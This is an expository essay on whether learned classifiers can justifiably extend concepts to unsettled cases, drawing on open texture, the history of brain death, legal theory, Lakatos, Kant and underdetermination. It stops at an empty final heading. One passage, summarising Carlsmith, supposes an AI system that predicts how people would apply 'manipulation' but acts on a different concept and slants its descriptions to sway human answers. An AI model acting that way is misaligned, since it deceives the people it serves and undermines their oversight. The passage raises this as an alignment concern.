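# Can learned classifiers extend concepts rationally to cases that existing use does not settle?

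## What does it mean for a case to defy a concept's existing use?

A classifier is a system that assigns inputs to categories. It might, for example, label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a photograph to one of several hundred kinds of object. The classifiers discussed here learned to do this from examples that people had already labelled. People apply a concept when they label examples, and sometimes a case comes up later that none of them had in mind. To extend a concept is to decide whether and how it applies to such a case. (Logicians use "extension" differently, to mean the set of things a term covers.) People often extend concepts in courts, hospitals and ordinary talk, and they usually expect one another to have reasons for doing so as they did. Whether a learned classifier could also extend a concept for reasons depends first on the kind of case it meets.

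### How a classifier learns

A typical classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input $x$ and returns a score for each label on a list that its designers drew up beforehand, and the label with the highest score is the answer. At the start of training the parameters are arbitrary, and so are the answers. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the scores for each example $x_i$ match the label $y_i$ that a person gave it. An algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ in many small steps, each in a direction that tends to lower the average

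$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Inputs and labels are all that enters this sum. The reasons people had for choosing the labels do not.

A system could achieve a low average error on the old examples just by storing them, so it has to be judged on new inputs. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, measures a system's ability to generalise by the gap between its performance on the old inputs and on the new. The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which the examples came, and an out-of-distribution case is an input of a kind that it contained very rarely or not at all. Arjovsky's example is a system that learns to translate English into French from United Nations documents. A test on further UN documents is in-distribution, because the new inputs come from the same source as the old. A test on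 sentences typed in by members of the public is out of distribution, because their phrasing is more colloquial and their word frequencies are different. Arjovsky stresses that no method can cope with out-of-distribution inputs without some assumption about how they relate to the training data, and that an assumption that holds for one task can be plainly false for another.

The colloquial sentence in this example has a right translation, which a bilingual speaker can give whether or not the system can. "Out of distribution" describes how a case relates to a set of training data, which is separate from how it relates to the people who use the concept.

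### Open texture and vagueness

Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the possibility that people have no answer ready when a new case arises. He introduced it in "Verifiability", a 1945 symposium paper attacking a crude form of verificationism, roughly the view that a statement means whatever would conclusively verify it. Suppose someone says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, and finds one, but the creature later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the way people have used "cat" doesn't decide between the two. Waismann's other well-known example is a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, yet emits a new sort of radiation. He conceded that such things do not happen, but argued that they might, and that a definition that seemed complete would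 then need changing.

He called this feature of concepts open texture. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of P or the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of *a*. Most terms for everyday objects seem to meet this condition.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People's use of vague words like "heap" and "pink" fluctuates, whereas they apply "gold" steadily and are in doubt only about the strange sample. He thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. In Shapiro and Roberts's example, speakers can make "tall" more precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No such agreement would have helped with the cat, because nobody knew where a rule was missing until it started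 growing. Shapiro (2025) adds that cases of open texture typically arise unexpectedly, whereas the borderline cases of a vague word turn up along a series of small steps.

Waismann's distinction between open texture and vagueness is disputed. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness, for giving a doubtful account of vagueness as fluctuating use, and for conflating what a word means with what a speaker can know. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether either is a kind of the other. Either way, there is still a practical difference between the growing cat and the man of middling height.

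A more serious doubt is whether the question about the strange gold really lacks an answer. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, words like "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and science has to find out what that nature is. The question would then have an answer that chemists had not yet discovered. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject the metaphysics behind this view, but they ask who determines that a given word is supposed to name a natural kind. They also point out that people classify for many purposes besides science. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. These points do not remove the doubt, which arises again in the case of death, where some participants think that biology fixes who is dead and others think that a society has to decide.

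### Three kinds of new case

Existing use settles some unfamiliar cases. If a classifier that learned "cat" from pictures of furry cats misclassifies a hairless one, the error is entirely due to the classifier, because anyone who knows cats will call it a cat.

Some cases are borderline. A man of 1.80 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and competent speakers disagree or decline to judge. Any exact cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but speakers know that it would be a height.

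A case can also be unsettled because criteria that used to occur together no longer do. Simon Blackburn's example in the *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, which Shapiro and Roberts quote, is "mother". Adoptive mothers and stepmothers aside, speakers could assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the foetus and reared the child. Reproductive medicine made it possible for three different women to do these things. Each of the three fully meets one criterion and fails the others. None is a mother to an intermediate degree, and "mother" had not been a vague word. Shapiro and Roberts describe this as the failure of a presupposition, but add that not every instance of open texture works this way. Waismann's gold, for example, keeps all its old marks and acquires a new one.

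### How "dead" came apart

The word "dead" went through the same change as "mother", and here doctors, courts and legislatures had to act.

Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew* that the brain dies without the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and that the heart and lungs stop without stimulation from the brain. For most of history, then, anyone who permanently lost one of these functions soon lost the others, and people could use the word "dead" without choosing among them. Records of deaths from that period could not have shown which function the word depended on. In a history of brain death, deGeorgia dates the first successful defibrillation of a human heart to 1947, positive-pressure ventilation to 1950 and the first mass-produced ventilator to 1955. Hospital beds began to fill with patients whose brains had permanently stopped working but whose hearts kept beating while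 ventilators breathed for them.

In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, led by the physician Henry Beecher, recommended irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. It gave two reasons: the burden that such patients placed on families, hospitals and others who needed the beds, and the controversy that "obsolete criteria" could cause over organs for transplantation. A patient met the new criterion by showing no response even to intense pain, no spontaneous movement or breathing (with the respirator off for three minutes) and no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, served as confirmation. Physicians had to rule out hypothermia and depressant drugs and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. According to the committee, the absence of a heartbeat had been a "sufficiently accurate"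 sign of death in the past because the brain would die within minutes once breathing and heartbeat stopped.

The law already had an answer for this case, but that does not prove the case was settled, because a rule can give an answer for a case nobody made it for. *Black's Law Dictionary* defined death by a total stoppage of the circulation. The Harvard committee itself described a 1958 decision in which the Supreme Court of Arkansas had to say whether a husband and wife died together in a car accident, although the wife lay in a coma for 17 days before doctors gave up. The court refused to hear medical evidence that she had died at once, and held that someone who is breathing is not dead. The committee told physicians to declare death before turning off the respirator, since under a strict application of existing law they would otherwise be turning it off on a living person. But the legal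 definition assumed that the stopping of the heart and the end of everything else were one event. Once they were two, physicians no longer agreed that the verdict "alive" followed from what anyone had meant by death.

Kansas passed the first statute in 1970, with separate definitions for the circulatory and the neurological criterion, and critics objected that it seemed to describe two different kinds of death. By 1980 several model laws were in use, and a patient might count as dead in one state and alive in another. What is now the Uniform Law Commission published the Uniform Determination of Death Act in August 1980, and a presidential commission defended it in July 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead after either the irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions or the "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The presidential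 commission rejected two alternatives, the philosopher Robert Veatch's proposal that permanent loss of consciousness should suffice and another group's requirement that the brain be completely destroyed. According to Clinton, the drafters deliberately left the relation between the Act's two criteria unexplained, because a philosophical position would have lost them support. This worked, and the Act is now law in thirty-seven states.

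The disputes it left have grown sharper. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat 2023) reports studies in which up to half of the patients who pass the standard tests for brain death still have some working hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate the body's water balance through hormones. These patients satisfy the doctors' tests but not the statute's requirement that "all functions" of the brain have ceased. According to Scientific American, no country requires doctors to check for the loss of this hormonal secretion. People also disagree about whether "irreversible" means that the function cannot be restored, or only that it will not restart on its own and nobody will try to restart it. The director of the presidential commission's staff told Bernat that the drafters had not noticed the difference. British doctors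 consider only the brainstem. A more basic dispute is whether a brain-dead body is biologically dead. Bernat's side holds that death is the end of the organism as a whole, even if machines sustain its parts. Opponents largely accept that definition but deny that brain death meets it.

From 2020 the Uniform Law Commission tried to revise the Act. One option in its draft replaced the whole-brain wording with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. NCBC and USCCB (2023), a Catholic bioethics centre and the conference of US Catholic bishops, objected that this would replace whole brain death with partial brain death. The Hastings Center recounts that more than 100 bioethicists co-signed a reply to an earlier proposal, agreeing that the Act needed revision but rejecting the direction. The Commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023.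 Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who led the drafting, write in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that a broadly acceptable definition needed more time and deliberation. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, attributes the pause to the commissioners learning that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis, whereas the Act had rested on the belief that the body dies soon after the brain.

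Thumma and his co-authors also report that doctors determine fewer than one in 200 American deaths by brain criteria, though about one in 50 of those in hospitals. A classifier fitted to death records at large would have very few such patients in its training data, while one fitted to an intensive-care unit's records would have many, each with whatever label the hospital had entered. People would disagree about these patients just as much whether or not they were out of distribution for the classifier.

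### Creative, rational, and the available answers

An extension of a concept is creative, as the term is used here, if no existing rule or close precedent yields it mechanically. The Harvard proposal qualifies because both the rule and the precedent went against it. An extension is rational if someone can justify it afterwards by showing that it fits earlier applications of the concept and the reasons behind them. It is easy to meet just one of these conditions. A coin toss can produce a verdict that no rule contains, and a clerk who applies the definitions in *Black's Law Dictionary* can always justify a verdict by citing the page.

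The Harvard record is mixed on rationality. The remark about the heartbeat is the right kind of justification, because the new criterion agrees with the old one in nearly every past case and explains why the old one worked. The need for beds and organs gives hospitals a reason to call these patients dead, but it doesn't show that they are dead. Clinton thinks that these practical origins left brain death without a conceptual foundation, which philosophers then had to supply. Their foundation, that the brain integrates the body, is partly a factual claim, and it may not hold if bodies can carry on for years without a functioning brain.

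A community can respond to a case of open texture in four ways. Shapiro and Roberts list the first three: applying the concept, withholding it, or splitting it by giving the word two senses or coining new words. The fourth is declining to decide. The Act applies the concept, while the physicians who in 1979 wanted every comatose patient to count as living withheld it. "Biological mother" and "gestational mother" are an example of splitting. Death has been harder to split because inheritance, burial and organ removal all depend on a single time of death, but New Jersey has partly done so. There, according to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, a person with a religious objection can require doctors to use the cardiopulmonary definition. For a classifier, declining to decide means abstaining, either by returning no label or by passing the case to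 a person. Declining also has consequences, as when the Commission paused and the 1980 wording stayed in force.

A classifier whose only labels are "dead" and "alive" can give only the first two of these responses. For every record, it outputs whichever label scores higher. It cannot answer "dead in one sense" unless its designers add that label, and it cannot abstain unless they add a rule for doing so.

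## What makes a new application justified rather than arbitrary?

A classifier that labels a brain-dead patient on a ventilator "dead" matches the Harvard committee's answer, but so would a coin flip half the time. If the committee's answer is justified and the coin flip's is not, the difference must lie in the reasons someone can give for the answer and in how those reasons relate to earlier uses of the word. Legal theorists, philosophers and a historian of mathematics have described that relation in quite different ways. They wrote mostly about human judgement in unsettled cases, so we can't test their accounts by counting correct answers. We can still work out what each account would have allowed the committee to do.

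### When a rule runs out

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart inferred that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and, around it, a "penumbra of debatable cases". Law needs the core because, as Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), no authority can direct each individual separately. The law therefore has to refer to classes of persons, acts and things, and it works only because most people can recognise the members of those classes.

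A judge has discretion in the penumbra. Nobody can deduce from the rule whether a bicycle is a vehicle, so the judge has to decide what the rule ought to cover, perhaps by weighing quiet in the park against the pleasure of children who cycle there. Hart did not think this made the decision arbitrary, because the judge chooses for reasons that concern what the rule is for and what would follow from each reading. Brian Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart's case for discretion was mainly a policy argument about how officials should apply rules. He also argues that readers have misunderstood Hart by assuming that he meant the same by "open texture" as Waismann, who had extreme hypothetical cases in mind, like the growing cat. Hart thought that lawmakers who tried to settle every case in advance would be deciding without knowing what the cases involved.

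Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* the same year. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to cover it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, says Fuller meant this counterexample to show that a rule's language alone could never determine any legal outcome.

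The brain-dead patient resembles the truck more than the bicycle, because a person with a beating heart was a core case of "alive". The Supreme Court of Arkansas applied the word that way in 1958. Doctors came to doubt that such patients were alive because, once a machine could keep a heart beating, they no longer saw the purpose of the heartbeat criterion. If lawmakers do have discretion over these patients, then on Hart's account the committee's worries about hospital beds and organs are legitimate, since anyone who decides how far a rule should reach may consider the consequences. That would justify treating the patients as dead for legal purposes, but it would give a relative who thinks the patient is alive and the law is wrong no reason to think otherwise.

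### Continuing what others began

Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have as much freedom as Hart gave them. In "The Model of Rules" (1967) he distinguished weak from strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must use judgement but can get the answer wrong. If he may pick any five, he has strong discretion, because no standard binds his choice. Dworkin thought judges in hard cases have only weak discretion, because legal principles still bind them when no rule settles the case. Roger Shiner thinks Hart partly brought this criticism on himself through the language and images he used to describe how common-law judges make rules.

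In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin compares judges to novelists writing a chain novel. Each novelist receives the chapters written so far and adds one, trying to make the whole the best single novel it can be. A novelist who inherits most of *A Christmas Carol* could not make Scrooge irredeemably wicked without turning much of the earlier text into nonsense. Several other readings would remain possible, and the novelist would have to choose the one that makes the best book. A judge likewise looks for a principle that fits enough of the earlier decisions and justifies them by showing them in their best moral light. One of Dworkin's cases concerned a woman who suffered shock after seeing her injured family in hospital, about two hours after a road accident. English courts had already compensated people who saw such accidents happen. The judge had to ask what principle would justify those awards,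 and whether it gave any reason to deny compensation to someone who first saw the injuries in hospital.

The test of fit does little to settle what counts as death, because "a person is dead when the heart has permanently stopped" and "a person is dead when the brain has permanently stopped" agree about nearly everyone who died before 1950. The choice therefore depends on which principle better explains why death should end a marriage, put a will into effect and permit a burial. People who value bodily life for itself disagree about this with people who value consciousness. Dworkin held that even such questions usually have a right answer. *Law's Empire* gives judges a way to argue for one, but the argument may not persuade a reasonable opponent. The dissertation *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982) makes a related objection to his earlier work, that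 Dworkin's distinction between a shared concept and rival conceptions of it cannot remove all non-trivial discretion from judging.

Robert Brandom also uses the common-law judge as a model, most fully in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a book on Hegel. On his account, the judge partly makes the rule that she claims to find. She has only earlier decisions to go on, and she treats some as precedents and sets others aside as mistakes. She arranges the precedents so that each appears to have made a rule a little more explicit, ending with the form she now applies. From the viewpoint of her decision, the rule was there all along, though from any earlier viewpoint several rules could still have emerged. In *Towards Reconciling Two Heroes* (2015), Brandom reads Hegel as holding an "exclusively retrospective conception of progress".

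The judge cannot invent whatever history she likes, because others will judge her in turn. She claims authority over later judges, who will have to deal with her decision as a precedent but can also classify it as a mistake. This check is looser for ordinary speakers, who mostly lack the rules courts have about whose decisions bind whom.

The Harvard committee's remark about the heartbeat fits Brandom's description closely. In this history, generations of doctors who listened for a heartbeat had been detecting brain death by a reliable sign, and the Arkansas decision is a mistake. But an opponent can write another history, in which doctors had always been looking for the end of circulation and the mistake came in 1968. Each side knows what it would have to produce, but in 1968 neither could yet point to later judges who had accepted its version.

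### Stretching "polyhedron"

Mathematicians have faced the same kind of question with fewer interests at stake. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed in the eighteenth century that the solids he considered all obey

$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners (vertices), edges and faces. Then people produced awkward solids. A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Imre Lakatos told the story as a classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963 and 1964, in which a teacher and his students argue about whether such things refute the theorem or are not polyhedra at all.

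One response is monster-barring. The defender of the theorem says that nobody meant to include picture frames and tightens the definition to exclude them. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes the method as dealing with objects that were not in mind when the conjecture was put forward. Each new counterexample then requires another clause. *Euler’s theorem under the microscope* gives the extreme case, in which someone defines a polyhedron as any three-dimensional shape for which $V - E + F = 2$. The theorem then has no counterexamples, but only because it has become true by definition.

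A second response, exception-barring, restricts the theorem to a domain where it seems safe, such as solids without dents or holes. Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails for the monster. In his proof, Augustin-Louis Cauchy treats a polyhedron as a hollow rubber surface, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. He then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle, which leaves $V - E + F$ unchanged because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Next he removes triangles from the outside in a suitable order, which also preserves the sum, until one triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Counting the face that he cut out at the start brings the total back to 2. The proof fails for a picture frame at the stretching step, because the frame still cannot be flattened after one face is removed. Lakatos's repair, which he called lemma-incorporation, makes the condition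 that the proof needs part of the theorem, which now applies to "simple" polyhedra, those that can be flattened in this way. This new concept excludes the frame for a reason independent of the need to save the theorem from it, and it also gives an answer for solids that nobody had yet thought of.

Late in Lakatos's dialogue, a character called Pi says that the frame did not contradict Euler's theorem under the original, tacit rules for the word "polyhedron", and that it became a counterexample only because people stretched the concept to include it. On this view, existing use had not settled whether the frame was a polyhedron, and both the critics who included it and the defenders who excluded it were deciding how to extend the word.

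Someone who says only that brain-dead patients are "not really alive, only artificially maintained" is doing what Lakatos called monster-barring, which means redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. The committee did better when it asked why a stopped heart had been a good sign of death. Later defenders offered something like a proof that these patients are dead, and one of its steps was that the brain integrates the body. Lakatos distinguished counterexamples that refute a step in a proof from those that refute its conclusion. Bodies that survive for years after the diagnosis count against the step. Whether they also refute the conclusion depends on whether another argument could support it, and philosophers have had to look for one.

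### Finding a concept for a case

So far the question has been whether a given word covers a case. Immanuel Kant thought that people sometimes have to start with the case instead. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he defined judgement as the ability to think of a particular thing as contained under something universal, such as a rule, principle or law. Judgement is determining when the person already has the universal and places the particular under it, and reflecting when the person has only the particular and must find a universal for it. *Subsuming ‘determining’ under ‘reflecting’* (Dunn, 2021) gives the example of a red coffee mug on a desk. Someone who already has the concepts "red" and "coffee mug" can apply them to the object. Someone who has never come across a mug has to consider the object, and presumably others like it, before arriving at the concept.

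Determining judgement is not mechanical either. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that if applying a rule always required another rule, the regress would never end. He concluded that applying rules well is a talent that can be practised but not taught. Interpreters disagree about what reflecting judgement is for. Béatrice Longuenesse and many others hold that it aims at producing concepts for later use, so reflection that yields no concept is incomplete. Dunn holds that reflecting is the basic activity of judgement and can be complete without producing a concept. If he is right, a person who considers a strange case carefully but forms no new concept has not necessarily failed to judge it.

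The particular case can also change a universal that the judge already has. Vaccarino Bremner (2022) argues this about moral principles in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, using a sequence of cases from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. In the sequence, causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a statutory punishment for a recognised offence, but it is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly. Each added fact reverses the verdict, and the principle "causing pain is wrong" does not list the facts to look for, so someone has to notice them. Vaccarino Bremner argues that people do this through reflecting judgement, and can then build what they notice into a revised principle.

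The Harvard committee's work looks like reflecting judgement, because the committee started with patients and had to find a concept that suited them. Once "irreversible coma" came with a list of tests, a doctor could apply it by determining judgement. The same term can thus require both kinds of judgement within a few years, though usually from different people.

In *Judging Machines*, Schubbach (2019) treats deep learning networks, the many-layered functions that most modern classifiers use, as machines that judge. He uses Kant's analysis to specify what type of judgement they are capable of. He starts from the premise that a network acquires its function through training, so nobody can explain or justify what it does by pointing to a procedure laid down beforehand. The computation is also barely explainable afterwards. He concludes that such networks need a new form of justification, which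 Kant's epistemology can help to specify.

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has those labels before any new case arrives, and in this respect its outputs resemble determining judgements. But nobody gave it the rule for applying them, which the training algorithm fitted to particular examples. A clerk asked why a patient counts as dead can cite the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, but a network's designers have no such definition to cite. They can report that the network was usually right about settled cases, which is good evidence that it will be right about the next settled case. This is much weaker evidence about a brain-dead patient, because the network could have learned any of several rules and done equally well on the earlier cases.

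### Agreement between principles and cases

Many philosophers now describe justification as mutual adjustment between principles and judgements about cases. Nelson Goodman gave the idea its modern form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with judgements she is confident of and proposes a principle to cover them. Any judgement or principle is open to revision, and when they conflict she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, until they agree.

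The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, uses the concept of knowledge as an example. Philosophers once proposed that knowledge is justified true belief. In a Gettier case, someone's justified belief is true only by luck, as when they read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, and most people deny that this is knowledge. Carlsmith says that such intuitions have limited weight, so a philosopher may give one up for a simpler or more attractive principle, and two careful philosophers may reach different conclusions.

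Reflective equilibrium can permit more than one answer to a new case. Some patients with a working hypothalamus meet doctors' tests for brain death but not the statute, which requires the whole brain to have stopped working. We could weaken that principle so that the hypothalamus does not count, or keep it and conclude that these patients are alive. Either change would make our beliefs consistent. Reflective equilibrium rules out keeping both the principle and the verdict that the patients are dead, but it does not determine which to revise.

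Carlsmith notes that people's intuitions and practices guide them over a limited range of cases, which he compares to a training distribution in machine learning. Beyond that range, they become less sure how a concept applies and what would count as applying it consistently. Philosophy, in the sense that interests him, is how people extend their concepts out of distribution. Most of his cases are ones that existing use does not settle.

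He then questions whether such extensions have a correct answer. One of his examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. The answer depends on a person's values, and on how they refine the concepts within those values. There may be no objectively right way to do this, but people can still want it done their way because it is theirs, though they may be unable to describe that way. This is why he calls his subject "human-like" philosophy rather than good or correct philosophy. He admits that humans differ, and compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whose values an AI system should follow.

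The essay belongs to a series on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes there for himself, argues that a system needs both the capability to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, although perhaps later than people need it, so he worries more about disposition. A system might be able to predict exactly how people would extend "manipulation" to a new way of influencing them, and then act on a different concept. Asking people would not always solve this, because they might not understand the case or have time to answer, and the system's description of the case could itself manipulate their answer.

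Carlsmith also suggests that stakes can fall as a case becomes less clear. Someone who values life need not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because it lacks much of what made life valuable in ordinary cases. This is plausible for the simulation but does not seem to hold for brain death, where relatives and surgeons may need a verdict within hours because the case is unclear. Carlsmith claims only that stakes can fall this way, and he gives "manipulation" as an example of a concept with difficult edge cases and very high stakes.

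If there is no correct extension for a new application to match, then "justified" has to mean something closer to "reached in a way that the people concerned would endorse on reflection". Justification is then relative to a community, but it is not a matter of taste, because people can be wrong about what they would endorse after learning more. Some supporters of the 1980 Act, for example, were evidently wrong about how long a body can survive.

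### Standards that develop with a practice

Lakatos's students ended up with a better idea of what a good theorem about polyhedra would be than they had at the start. Peli Grietzer makes a more general claim of this kind in *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient. He defines a practice as a self-developing, self-promoting network of actions, dispositions to act, resources and criteria for evaluating actions. He calls a practice eudaimonic, from the Greek word for flourishing, when actions that score well by its own criteria reliably help bring about further actions that score well.

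Grietzer's main example comes from Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many separate virtues, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems, and then says that the best work is also part of a larger story that leads to more good work of many types. Mathematicians sometimes sense that a result is "on to something" before they can say what. According to Grietzer, such work improves both the conditions for later work and mathematicians' grasp of the standard they use to judge it. People who learn a standard partly by continuing a practice do not fully grasp that standard when they first apply it.

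On this view, part of the justification for an extension comes only after it is made. Sorting solids by the value of $V - E + F$, instead of requiring it to be 2, turned out to be useful across a large part of topology, which is a reason to think that people were right to count the picture frame as a polyhedron. Grietzer does not offer "good work causes more good work" as a full definition of good work, and it could not be one, because growth supports an extension only if it serves the purpose the concept already had. Transplant medicine grew after doctors accepted brain death, but it would have grown whether the patients were dead or the new criterion was merely convenient for surgeons.

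### Is justification after the fact too cheap?

An ingenious person can make almost any decision look like the natural continuation of past ones. Suppose a hospital administrator proposes that a person is dead when the heart stops or, if the person is in a coma on a ventilator, when the hospital needs the bed. This principle agrees with every death recorded before there were ventilators, and a determined lawyer could probably arrange the precedents to lead up to it. If retrospective justification supports this principle as well as it supports the committee's, then it cannot distinguish justified applications from arbitrary ones, and Brandom's judge and Dworkin's novelist are only telling good stories. The worry is more serious for language models, which can write a fluent defence of either verdict on request.

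The objection defeats the simple view that fitting the past is enough, but the accounts above contain better replies. Lakatos's example suggests comparing what two repairs imply for other cases. "Whatever flattens" lets a mathematician predict that the formula will hold for the next solid that flattens, whereas "whatever obeys the formula" implies nothing about the next solid until someone counts its edges. Likewise, nobody could say why the need for a bed should make one comatose patient dead and leave another alive, or why it should not also make a conscious patient in the next room count as dead. The administrator has to block that last inference with another exception. A reason that can fail in later cases commits whoever gives it to more than the case at hand. Defenders of brain death took this risk when they said that the brain integrates the body, because observation could count against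 the claim, and it has.

A verdict can also depend on how a case is described when it should depend on reasons. Vaccarino Bremner recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing a water supply and poisoning the inhabitants, and a principle may permit the act under one of these descriptions and forbid it under another. A ventilated patient can be truthfully described as both "a woman with a beating heart" and "a body whose brain has permanently stopped". A judge who heard the full facts both times but changed the verdict when the phrase changed would be responding to the phrase. But someone who says "bullying" where another says "teasing" has already partly decided what to do, so a fair test has to keep the facts fixed and leave out words that assume an answer.

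Brandom's judge is answerable to later judges, and Carlsmith's standard is what people would endorse on reflection. Both make the reaction of informed critics relevant, but what those critics accept matters. The drafters of the 1980 Act, for example, obtained broad agreement on a text but little on its justification. Carlsmith warns that a consensus in philosophy is not ground truth in the way a measurement is. Agreement is more informative when someone who opposes the verdict concedes that the reasons for it bear on the question.

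These replies yield four marks that an experimenter could look for in a person or a machine.

| Mark | How to test for it | What could pass without being justified |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with precedent | Compare the verdict and its stated principle with earlier decisions that the system did not select | A principle with a separate exception for every awkward case |
| Reasons that carry to further cases | Record the reason first; have people who have not seen the system's later verdicts work out what it implies for new cases; then compare | A reason too vague to imply anything |
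| Stability under rewording | Present the same facts in other words and in another order | A system that gives every case the same label |
| Acceptance by informed critics | Ask people who know the practice, including opponents of the verdict, whether the reasons are relevant | Fluent prose, or a bias that the critics share |

A coin toss fails the rewording test because it can produce different answers for the same facts. A classifier that outputs only a label can be consistent with precedent and stable under rewording, but it gives no reason that people could apply to other cases or criticise. A language model can give a reason, but that reason may not explain its decision. Passing all four tests on request would be evidence of what Carlsmith calls capability, but evidence of disposition would have to come from cases the system decides without being asked to justify itself.

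The marks also allow more than one answer. A British doctor who looks only at the brainstem and an American doctor who follows the whole-brain standard could each cite precedent, apply the same reasons to new patients, give the same answer when a case is reworded, and earn the respect of informed opponents. They could still disagree about whether a particular patient is dead.

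## Do labelled examples determine how a concept extends?

In a simplified case, we can count the rules that a network could have learned from its earlier patients. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient's heart beats, whether the patient breathes unaided and whether the brain works. These three yes/no signs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Suppose also that the signs have always been present or absent together, as they nearly always were before ventilators. The examples then include only two combinations, all present (labelled "alive") and all absent (labelled "dead"). Each of the other six could get either label, so 2⁶ = 64 different classifiers agree with every example. One of those six combinations describes a ventilated patient whose heart beats but who can't breathe unaided and whose brain has stopped working. Of the 64 classifiers, 32 label this patient alive and 32 label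 the patient dead.

All 64 classifiers would still fit if we added a million more records of the same kind. This is called underdetermination, which means that many incompatible rules fit the same finite set of examples. With $k$ signs instead of three, the same two examples leave $2^{2^k-2}$ classifiers, a number with 308 digits when there are ten signs. A label for the ventilated patient would rule out half of the 64, but someone would first have to decide what that label should be.

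### What has to be added to the examples

Many of the 64 classifiers are absurd. Some classify a patient as alive if he has only a heartbeat, but as dead if he also breathes. If we require that an extra sign of life never changes "alive" to "dead", 18 classifiers remain, and 13 of them classify the ventilated patient as dead. That majority is not evidence about the patient, because nobody has a reason to give the 18 classifiers equal weight.

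Actual learning methods make stronger assumptions. One common method gives each sign a weight, adds up the weights of the signs that are present, and puts the boundary between the two labels as far as possible from the examples on either side. Given these two examples, it would weight the three signs equally and label a patient alive if at least two were present. The ventilated patient has only one, so it would label him dead. But if the hospital had recorded the heartbeat in three ways, as a pulse, a blood pressure and an electrical trace, he would have three signs out of five, and the same method would label him alive, even though the patients and the labels on the two examples had not changed.

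A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its examples equally well. Here the bias includes a record-keeping choice that nobody intended as a view about death. Some methods keep several rules instead of choosing one, but they also need a bias to determine which rules to keep.

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem (1996) generalises the count. Let $f$ be a target function, meaning a true labelling of every possible input, and let $\mathrm{err}(A,f)$ be the share of inputs outside the training set that algorithm $A$ is expected to get wrong when $f$ is the truth. Then for any two algorithms $A$ and $B$,

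$$\sum_f \mathrm{err}(A,f)=\sum_f \mathrm{err}(B,f).$$

In the hospital example, 32 of the 64 possible truths agree with whichever label an algorithm gives the ventilated patient. The same holds for the other five combinations, so every algorithm gets three of the six right on average.

The theorem assumes that every target function counts equally in the average. Almost all of these functions have no pattern, so the labels on old inputs carry no information about the labels on new ones. Real labels do follow patterns, so the theorem allows some algorithms to be better than others at recognising cats. It implies that an algorithm's advantage depends on how well its bias suits the problem. For settled cases, such as the hairless cat, we can check how well the bias suits the problem by comparing the algorithm's outputs with the right answers. This check was not available for ventilated patients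 in 1968, because there was no agreed target function.

### Grue and quus

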